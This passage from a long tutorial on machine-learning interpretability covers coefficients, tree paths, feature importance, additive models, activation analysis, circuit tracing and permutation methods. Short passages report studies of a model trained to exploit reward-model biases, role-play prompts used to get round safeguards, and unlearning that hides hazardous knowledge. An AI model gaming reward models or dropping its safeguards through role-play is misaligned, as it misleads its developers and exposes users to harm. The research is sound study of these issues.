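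The tutorial then refits the model 25 times, each time on four fifths of the records. The coefficients of age and experience vary widely and fall into two groups. In one, experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in the other the signs are reversed.

A likely reason is that experience equals age minus years of education minus six. This is true of all five records that the tutorial prints, and the averages for the whole dataset fit the same formula. If it holds for nearly everyone, people with the same education and experience are almost always the same age, so the data contain hardly any of the comparisons that the age coefficient describes. Training could also add any amount to the age coefficient and subtract the same amount from the education and experience coefficients, and the predictions would barely change once the constant was adjusted.

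Coefficients are easier to interpret when they are combined to describe differences that can occur between real people. A person who is a year older with the same schooling also has a year more experience, so the logarithm of pay changes by 0.035 − 0.031 = 0.004, or about 1% more pay. A person of the same age with an extra year of schooling has a year less experience, so the change is 0.055 − 0.035 = 0.020, or about 5% more pay. The 13% figure would apply only if someone could gain a year of schooling without getting older or losing a year of experience.

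The tutorial compares several remedies. Dropping age makes the coefficient of experience much more stable. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives both variables small positive coefficients and predicts about as well as before. Lasso, which uses a different penalty and sets some coefficients to exactly zero, removes one of the two variables, but both coefficients still vary a lot between refits. An employer asking whether the model favours older workers could therefore conclude that it penalises age, rewards it slightly or ignores it, depending on the version inspected.

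Any of these coefficients may differ from the causal effect. According to the tutorial, more able people may stay in education longer and also earn more at any level of education, which would inflate the education coefficient. A suppressor variable can even have a large coefficient while being unrelated to the outcome.

### Decision paths

A decision tree sends each record through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The obvious local explanation is the path, meaning the tests along the way and their results. Trees are considered clear largely because of this path. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+", a claim that *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes and disputes.

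However, a path can include conditions that made no difference to the decision. Suppose the lender uses a small tree that first approves anyone with an income above 1, then approves anyone else whose spending is below −1. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and spending of −1.5 gets the explanation "income is not above 1 and spending is below −1, so approve". The income condition is true but irrelevant, because the tree would also have approved the applicant with a higher income. A reader could easily conclude that a modest income had helped.

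Paths in deeper trees can contain more irrelevant conditions. If a tree approves people who meet any one of ten conditions, and tests the conditions one after another, the path for an applicant who meets only the tenth includes nine irrelevant entries. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reviews proofs that paths can be arbitrarily redundant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that trees should be explained rather than serve as explanations, partly because people can relate only a few concepts at once.

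The proposed replacement is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of the applicant's values that fixes the decision whatever the other values are. In the example, this set contains only the spending of −1.5. A sufficient reason also avoids a second weakness of paths, which depend on how the tree is arranged. A tree that tested spending first would make the same decision as the original for every possible applicant, but this applicant's path would be one test long.

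### Impurity-based importance

Nobody can read hundreds of trees in a random forest one by one, so people use a score that summarises the splits. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, give the usual definition. It starts from the Gini impurity of a node t, a point in the tree that some of the records reach:

Γ(t) = Σ p_j(1 − p_j)

Here p_j is the share of the node's records that belong to class j. The impurity is 0 if all records belong to the same class, and 0.5 if they are divided evenly between two classes. The decrease in impurity from a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two branches, weighted by their sizes. The importance of a variable is the sum of these decreases over all splits on that variable, divided by the number of trees. Software usually also weights each decrease by the share of records that reach the node.

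A node with ten applicants, five of whom repaid, has an impurity of 0.5. A split on income sends five applicants to each branch, with four repayers in one and one in the other. Each branch has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the split adds 0.18 to the importance of income.

In the lender's data, the same calculation depends heavily on the order of the splits. Suppose a tree has to predict whether the outcome is above zero. Splitting at the average income gives one branch in which 57% of outcomes are positive and another in which 43% are, which reduces impurity by only 0.01. Once a tree has narrowed income down to a small range, a split on spending separates the outcomes much better and gets a higher score. The two variables can therefore get very different scores within one tree although they matter equally. A large forest should even out this difference, but its scores have no sign,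 so they would not show that income raises the outcome and spending lowers it.

A bigger problem is bias towards variables with many distinct values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated it in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using simulated datasets of 120 records. Each dataset had one continuous variable and four categorical ones, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Even when none of the variables was related to the outcome, the average importance scores over 1,000 runs strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories.

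Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category variable informative, so that the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity-based importance still failed to identify it, while permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of runs with the same kind of forest.

This happens because a tree tries every possible split and keeps the best. A variable with two categories can be split in only one way, one with four in seven ways, and one with twenty in 524,287 ways. With so many attempts, some split on a useless variable will probably look good by chance. The high score is accurate in the sense that the forest did split on the noise, which made its predictions worse. In the same simulation, it misclassified 40% of new records, compared with 34% for a forest that chose its variables with statistical tests.

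scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* shows the same effect in data on the passengers of the Titanic. The developers added two columns of random numbers, one continuous and one with three values, and trained a forest to predict who survived. The continuous random column came out as one of the most important variables by impurity, but its permutation importance on held-out passengers was close to zero. The forest was right about every passenger in the training set and 81% of the others, so it had evidently used the random columns to memorise individuals. When the developers required at least 20 passengers in each leaf, the random columns mattered less and accuracy on held-out passengers rose to 83%.

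*A comparison of random forest and its Gini importance* notes that the bias doesn't arise in spectral data, where every variable is continuous and allows the same number of splits. For mixed data, Nembrini and colleagues developed a correction that also lets the trees split on a shuffled version of each variable. The shuffled version has the same number of distinct values but no relation to the outcome, so any importance it gains is bias, which the method subtracts from the original variable's importance.

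### Additive models

An additive model replaces the straight lines of a linear model with curves:

f = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each curve depends on one variable, and an inspector can plot it. The slope of the income curve at a given income shows how much a small rise in income would change the prediction. If the curve averages zero over the data, its height at an applicant's income is income's contribution to that applicant's prediction. For the lender's exact model, the curves are straight lines with slopes of 1 and −1.

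One common generalized additive model (GAM) is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a newer one, GAMformer, in which a pretrained neural network estimates the curves in a single pass.

This reading no longer works when variables interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the lender's model were f = x1 − x2 + x1·x2. An extra unit of income would then add 1 + x2, which is 3 for someone with spending of 2 and −1 for someone with spending of −2. EBMs can include terms for pairs of variables, which an inspector can plot as heatmaps. But the income curve then no longer gives the effect of income, and it isn't unique. The same model can be written as −x2 + x1·(1 + x2), with no separate income curve. Software has to choose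 between such versions by a convention, such as requiring each pair term to average zero along both of its variables.

Leaving out the pair terms makes each curve readable again, but correlation can then hide an interaction completely. Suppose the true outcome were x1·x2, a pure interaction. For any two numbers,

x1·x2 = ½x1² + ½x2² − ½(x1 − x2)²

The last term hardly varies among the lender's applicants, because their income and spending are so similar. An additive model with two U-shaped curves, ½x1² and ½x2², would therefore account for about 99% of the variance. The lender would have no reason to suspect an interaction until it met an applicant with an income of 2 and spending of −2. The model would predict 4 for this applicant, but the true outcome is −4.

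If the variables were uncorrelated, the additive model would account for none of the variance and the lender would notice immediately. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as giving up performance for readability on datasets dominated by complex interactions. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents an additive model built from simple rules and mentions credit screening as a use. It warns that such rules may reflect bias or sampling patterns and should not be treated as causal thresholds unless people who know the field have checked them.

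### Do simple models explain themselves?

Some researchers hold that a simple model is its own explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models wherever possible, rather than on black boxes with explanations attached. This argument is strong in one respect, because an explanation of a black box may misdescribe it. A linear model uses its coefficients directly to compute its predictions, so nobody has to check that they match the model.

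Someone can know a model's exact rule without understanding its decisions, partly because the rule may be large. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable only if every decision has both a short sufficient reason and a short list of changes that would reverse it. Among commonly used model families, only trees with a small fixed limit on their depth meet this standard. Linear models can fail it badly. If a linear model approves applicants who answer yes to at least 51 of 100 questions, the shortest sufficient reason for approving an applicant with exactly 51 lists all 51 answers.

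Real models also get large quickly. The ten variables in the wage example already produce 19 coefficients, because most categories get a column each. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and measured the size of some of the resulting models. Adding squares and products of variables to a linear model improved its predictions but greatly increased the number of terms. A method that searches for the smallest good tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, but their predictions were slightly worse. Even among models considered simple, a more accurate one can therefore be harder to read.

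Correlated inputs are the more serious difficulty, because they affect small models as well. Most people would misinterpret the wage model's age coefficient, even though it is a single number that anyone can read. An inspector can see exactly what a simple model computes, but still has to work out which comparisons correspond to real people and which tests on a path mattered.

### Accuracy

The argument for simple models also depends on how much accuracy they give up. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the stronger claim that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy and that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data (data in rows and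 columns).

More recent evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win on 91% of datasets. The table below shows some of the October 2026 standings from *TabAbax* (2026). Its last column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error than the method in that row.

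| Method | All datasets | Classification | Regression | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (highest overall) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 18% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

The last three rows are for tuned models, with several versions of each combined. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scored 1,220 overall.

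Additive models hold up fairly well against boosted trees, for years the standard choice for such data. The ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM on about 59% of classification datasets, but on 84% of regression datasets, where the target is a number. Linear models do far worse in regression. Billa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a comparison that included no black boxes. EBMs clearly led in regression and linear models were near the bottom, while in classification the results of most methods were hard to tell apart.

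However, the best available models have since improved. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, the leading method was rated 1,569, only 123 points above XGBoost. By October 2026, the lead over XGBoost was about 600 points. The new leaders are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and the ratings imply that the top one beats the EBM on about 98% of datasets. Ratings from different sets of models are only roughly comparable, but this change is large enough that the general claim of no loss in accuracy no longer holds for tabular data.

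A lender cannot tell from an average over 51 datasets how accurate a simple model would be on its own data compared with a complex one. In the running example, a linear model with two coefficients makes no errors, so no pretrained network could be more accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving to an additive model and then to more complex models, and measuring the improvement at each step. The lender can then see how much accuracy it would lose by using a rule that its staff can read.

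## What can be read from the inside of a neural network?

The weights of a neural network are as open to inspection as the coefficients of a linear model, but a single weight reveals much less. Suppose the lender replaces its linear model with a small network of two units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

f = h1 − h2

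This network returns exactly x1 − x2, like the linear model. If the lender multiplies both weights going into h1 by ten and divides h1's weight in the output by ten, every prediction stays the same, although the weight on income in h1 has risen from 1 to 10. A network with four units, one each for the positive and negative parts of income and of spending, can compute the same rule, yet none of its units measures the gap between income and spending. A weight's meaning therefore depends on the weights around it, and a large language model has billions of them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know the mathematics of such a network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

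Inspectors therefore mostly study activations, the values that units take for a given input. For an applicant with an income of 1.5 and spending of 1.2, h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations vary, so an inspector can check what they vary with.

### PCA on activations

The activations of one layer for one input form a list of numbers, like the lender's record of one applicant. An inspector can put many such lists in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and run PCA on it. The mathematics is the same as before, but the method is now model-specific because the columns are the units of one network.

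*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) applies this method to the characters that language models can play. Developers train these models to respond as a helpful assistant, but a user can ask them to play a pirate or a ghost. The researchers drew up 275 roles and wrote five instructions for each. Three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged which responses were in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over those responses, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. The resulting tables had between 377 and 463 rows, depending on the model.

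Between 4 and 19 components were enough to capture 70% of the variance in these tables. The first component was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. Each model's ordinary assistant responses fell almost at the edge of this component's range, about 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but well inside the range on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues concluded that the first component roughly measures how far a model is from its default character.

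As with any PCA, the result depends on the choice of rows. A list consisting mostly of kinds of accountant would probably have produced a different first component. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", and again found a leading component that separated assistant-like traits from the rest. For other models, they still recommend the more direct method of subtracting the average activations of the roles from those of the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In 18,777 responses from real chats, the principal components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

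### Directions that matter to the prediction

PCA on activations has the same weakness as PCA on data, because the direction with the most variance may have no effect on the output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, proposed principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) to deal with this. Let a be the list of activations for an input, and u a direction whose squared weights add up to 1. PCA without centring looks for the u that maximises the average of (u·a)². PRCA instead maximises the average of

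(u·a)(u·c)

where c describes how strongly the output responds to each unit. To obtain c, an attribution method first divides the prediction among the units, and the analyst then divides each unit's share by its activation. The solution is again an eigenvector, but of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ, where PCA uses the average of aaᵀ. If c equals a, the two methods give the same answer.

Suppose two units of a network hold the lender's x1 and x2, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Then c is (1, −1) for every applicant. Among applicants with a prediction above zero, PCA still picks the level direction, (1, 1)/√2, because it has most of the variance. But u·c is zero for that direction, so PRCA gives it no relevance. For the gap direction, (1, −1)/√2, the product (u·a)(u·c) is x1 − x2, which is the entire prediction, so PRCA picks the gap. The analysis is restricted to positive predictions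 because, over all applicants, positive and negative contributions would cancel and PRCA would find nothing. Chormai and colleagues likewise analyse one class of images at a time.

Researchers tested the method on image classifiers by keeping a single direction in one layer and using it to rank the patches of an image by relevance. They then removed the patches in that order and measured how quickly the evidence for the correct class disappeared. A lower score means the evidence disappeared faster, so the direction was closer to what the network relied on.

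| What the explanation keeps | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |

In NFNet-F0, the direction of greatest variance performed worse than a random direction. In ResNet18, however, the difference between PCA and PRCA was well within the margin of error. Any faults in the attribution method that supplies c also affect PRCA.

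A single direction can't separate the different things a network responds to, so Chormai and colleagues also developed a version that divides a layer into several groups of directions. For one image that a network classified as "basketball", the groups corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

### Dictionaries of features

A language model has to represent far more concepts than the four groups that may be enough for one class of image. According to a widely held hypothesis called superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is to train a second model, a sparse dictionary, that describes the activations using a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature here is a pattern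 inside the network, not an input variable.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts two kinds of dictionary, sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a network's activations, and transcoders, which learn to imitate what one of its layers does to its input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder on language models made by Anthropic. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with layers of neurons, called MLP layers, which process each token separately. The cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLP layers.

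At each layer, the transcoder multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of learned weights, and any feature whose result is below a threshold stays at zero. Each active feature then adds a learned vector to the predicted output of that MLP layer and of every later one. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two terms:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖w_i‖·a_i)

Here y is the true output of an MLP layer and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, so the first term penalises errors. In the second term, a_i is the activation of feature i, w_i contains the vectors that the feature adds, and c is a constant. Since tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, this term roughly counts the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but larger errors.

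The result is a global description, because the same dictionary applies to every input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest dictionary had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. They might find, for example, that it responds to mentions of Texas.

This description is incomplete. The reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller research model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the smaller model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. The dictionary, with 30 million entries, is also too large for anyone to read, and its weights are hard to interpret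 because many of the connections between features are interference.

### Tracing a single prompt

These problems are smaller for a single prompt, where only a few of the features are active. Ameisen and colleagues make a version of the transcoder model for that prompt alone. They add correction terms for the reconstruction errors, so that its output matches the original exactly, and fix the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

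A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The incoming links of a feature add up to its total input. This is the same calculation as multiplying a coefficient by an applicant's income, except that it applies to every step inside the network.

In the lender's two-unit network, the graph for the applicant with an income of 1.5 and spending of 1.2 has two links to h1, +1.5 from income and −1.2 from spending. They add up to 0.3, which h1 passes to the output. If the two values were swapped, the graph would run through h2 instead. The explanation is therefore local, and the graph for one applicant may differ from the graph for another.

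Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as would be expected if the model had memorised a link between the two cities.

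The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas features to reach its original answer, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

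The published cases are successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of a graph's nodes, and the researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

One cause of failure is that the method doesn't explain attention. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as correct. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on attention. The graphs may also misrepresent the model's mechanism. When the researchers disturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the effects were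 reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

A finding about one model may not apply to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found little such planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, although these models often rhymed successfully.

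### Are single neurons readable after all?

Dictionaries take a lot of effort to train and never fit perfectly, so they are worth using only if individual neurons are hard to read. Researchers used to think neurons were, but now they disagree. The older view relies on cases such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

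Early estimates of the share of interpretable neurons varied widely. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of ordinary neurons, and for 60% after a change to the activation function. An automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That figure appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the project and has since changed his mind.

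Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions started with one function and acquired related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

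*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic alignment blog, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these additions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* (2026) as a way to find out which concepts are present partway through a model's layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. From its inputs alone, the neuron would seem polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

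This is consistent with the older observation, because the neuron does respond to unrelated inputs. It suggests that such neurons are easier to understand than they seemed if the inspector also looks at their outputs. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% can't be combined, because they measure different things.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Cammarata's claims more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so even a vague description of a neuron's topic might do well. In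 a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, responded with measurements on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. Even if each neuron has a clear job, an inspector has to read more of them to account for one token in a bigger model. Shone and Dunlap's results point the same way, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

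Researchers also disagree about whether dictionaries are better than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders substantially outperformed neurons with weak activations removed, on measures of error, sparsity and interpretability. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits with neurons alone. The two teams used different models and compared neurons with different kinds of dictionary, so both results may be right.

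Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, neurons would be a good unit for reading what a layer computes, but reading the residual stream directly would still require separating the features that overlap in it.

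The strong form of the older view, that neurons are mostly unreadable, looks wrong for current language models. Neurons are a reasonable place to start because they are already part of the model and need no extra training, but they are not always the best tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

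Some large teams have become less interested in listing every part of a network, whether neurons or features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

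### Present in the network or used by it

Reading a concept from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose again that two units hold an applicant's income and spending and that the output is the difference. An inspector could train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from activations, to recover the applicant's general level of income and spending. The probe would be perfectly accurate because this level is the sum of the two activations scaled by a constant, but the network's predictions don't depend on the level.

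To find out whether a network uses some information, an inspector has to intervene. Ablation removes a unit or direction, for example by setting it to zero. If the lender removes the level from every applicant's activations, no prediction changes, but removing the gap makes every prediction zero. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding the same amount to the income and spending units leaves the prediction unchanged, while adding to income and subtracting from spending raises it.

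A feature can also be active without having much effect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues in a set, whatever their topic, so its activity alone couldn't show which answers it had influenced. Suppressing the features related to these biases reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, by contrast, most of the support in the graph came by routes that did not involve these features. They still had some influence, because steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables".

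Lu and colleagues also used interventions to test the Assistant Axis. When they steered models away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more often. Asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but after steering it described being born in São Paulo. The researchers then tried a milder intervention that changes the activations h only if they have moved too far from the assistant end:

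h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum value. The formula raises h·v to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get round a model's safeguards, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose those settings partly for their effect on such prompts, so the reduction could be smaller on new ones. The axis is only a rough guide to harm. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful responses.

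Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction for the labelled concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A label based on one strength could therefore be wrong at another. Steering may also push activations to values that no real input produces, where the network's behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works.

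Ablation can also make important units look unimportant. If a network outputs the larger of two identical units, and their value is positive, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. An inspector who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the prediction depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues note that mechanisms often work in parallel like this, so a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary.

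Information that a network doesn't currently use may still matter. Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on knowledge of cyberattacks and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

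## How is a variable's influence on the model as a whole measured?

An inspector who cannot see inside a model, or cannot make sense of what is there, can still change its inputs and watch its predictions. The common methods differ in what they change and what they hold fixed:

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | One variable, shuffled among all records | The model and the other variables |
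| Conditional permutation importance | One variable, redrawn from records with similar values of the other variables | The model, the other variables and their relationship with this one |
| Drop-and-refit | The model, retrained without one variable | The records and the training method |
| Partial dependence | One variable, set to the same value in every record | The model and the other variables |
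| Accumulated local effects | One variable, moved a short distance from its real value | The model and the other variables |
| Main Sobol index | All the other variables | The model and this variable |
| Total Sobol index | This variable | The model and all the other variables |

In the running example these methods give very different figures for income, although the model has only two parameters and makes no errors.

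### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. It is the model's average error after the inspector shuffles one variable's column, minus the average error before:

PI_j = (1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i^π)) − (1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i))

Here L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference, and x_i^π is record i with its value of variable j replaced by one from another record. Because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, inspectors shuffle several times and average the results. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that common software shuffles five times by default, although the usual advice is at least 30.

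If the lender shuffles income, an applicant's outcome is still x1 − x2, but the model predicts x1′ − x2, where x1′ is another applicant's income. The error is x1′ − x1, the difference between two unrelated values that each have a variance of 1, so the average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The error before shuffling was 0, so the permutation importance of income is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for spending.

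Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this result. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a variable's expected permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The correlation between the variables doesn't appear in the formula. Permutation importance therefore adds no information to the scaled coefficients here, and it loses their signs.

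A lender that ignored both variables and predicted the average outcome for everyone would have a squared error of only 0.2, the variance of the outcome. Shuffling one column raises a perfect model's error to 2, ten times as much, so permutation importance doesn't measure the share of a model's accuracy that a variable provides.

### Records that never occur

The error gets so large because shuffling pairs high incomes with low spending and low incomes with high spending. About four in a million real applicants have an income that exceeds their spending by two standard deviations or more, but after shuffling, about eight in a hundred do. Most of the measured importance therefore comes from combinations of income and spending that real applicants almost never have.

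This matters because the model's behaviour for such people may not be meaningful. The lender's linear model happens to be correct everywhere, but the version that caps its predictions at 1.5 and −1.5 is not. The cap affects 29% of the shuffled records but hardly any real applicants. The permutation importance of income is therefore 2 for the uncapped model and about 1.2 for the capped one, even though no realistic amount of test data would show which model is better.

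Statisticians call this problem extrapolation, because the inspector judges the model in a region where it had no training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention shuffled datasets that contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) discusses models that classify flashes of light in the atmosphere. One of their variables is a density, calculated from the brightness, width and length of the flash. If an analyst shuffles only the brightness, the density no longer matches the values it is calculated from, and the record describes a flash that could not occur in nature.

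More test records from the lender would not help, because they would come from the same narrow region and still barely cover the combinations that shuffling creates. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), estimates of permutation importance are reliable only under an extra assumption, roughly that the data cover these combinations.

### Redrawing and refitting

Conditional permutation importance avoids impossible records by replacing an applicant's income with a value that is plausible given their spending. In the lender's data, people with spending x2 have an average income of 0.9·x2, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 around that average. The real income and the redrawn one are independent draws from this distribution, so their squared difference averages 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, and the error rises from 0 to 0.38.

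Another method, often called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is to remove the income column and train a new model on the remaining data. The best prediction from spending alone is 0.9·x2 − x2 = −0.1·x2, which has a squared error of 0.19.

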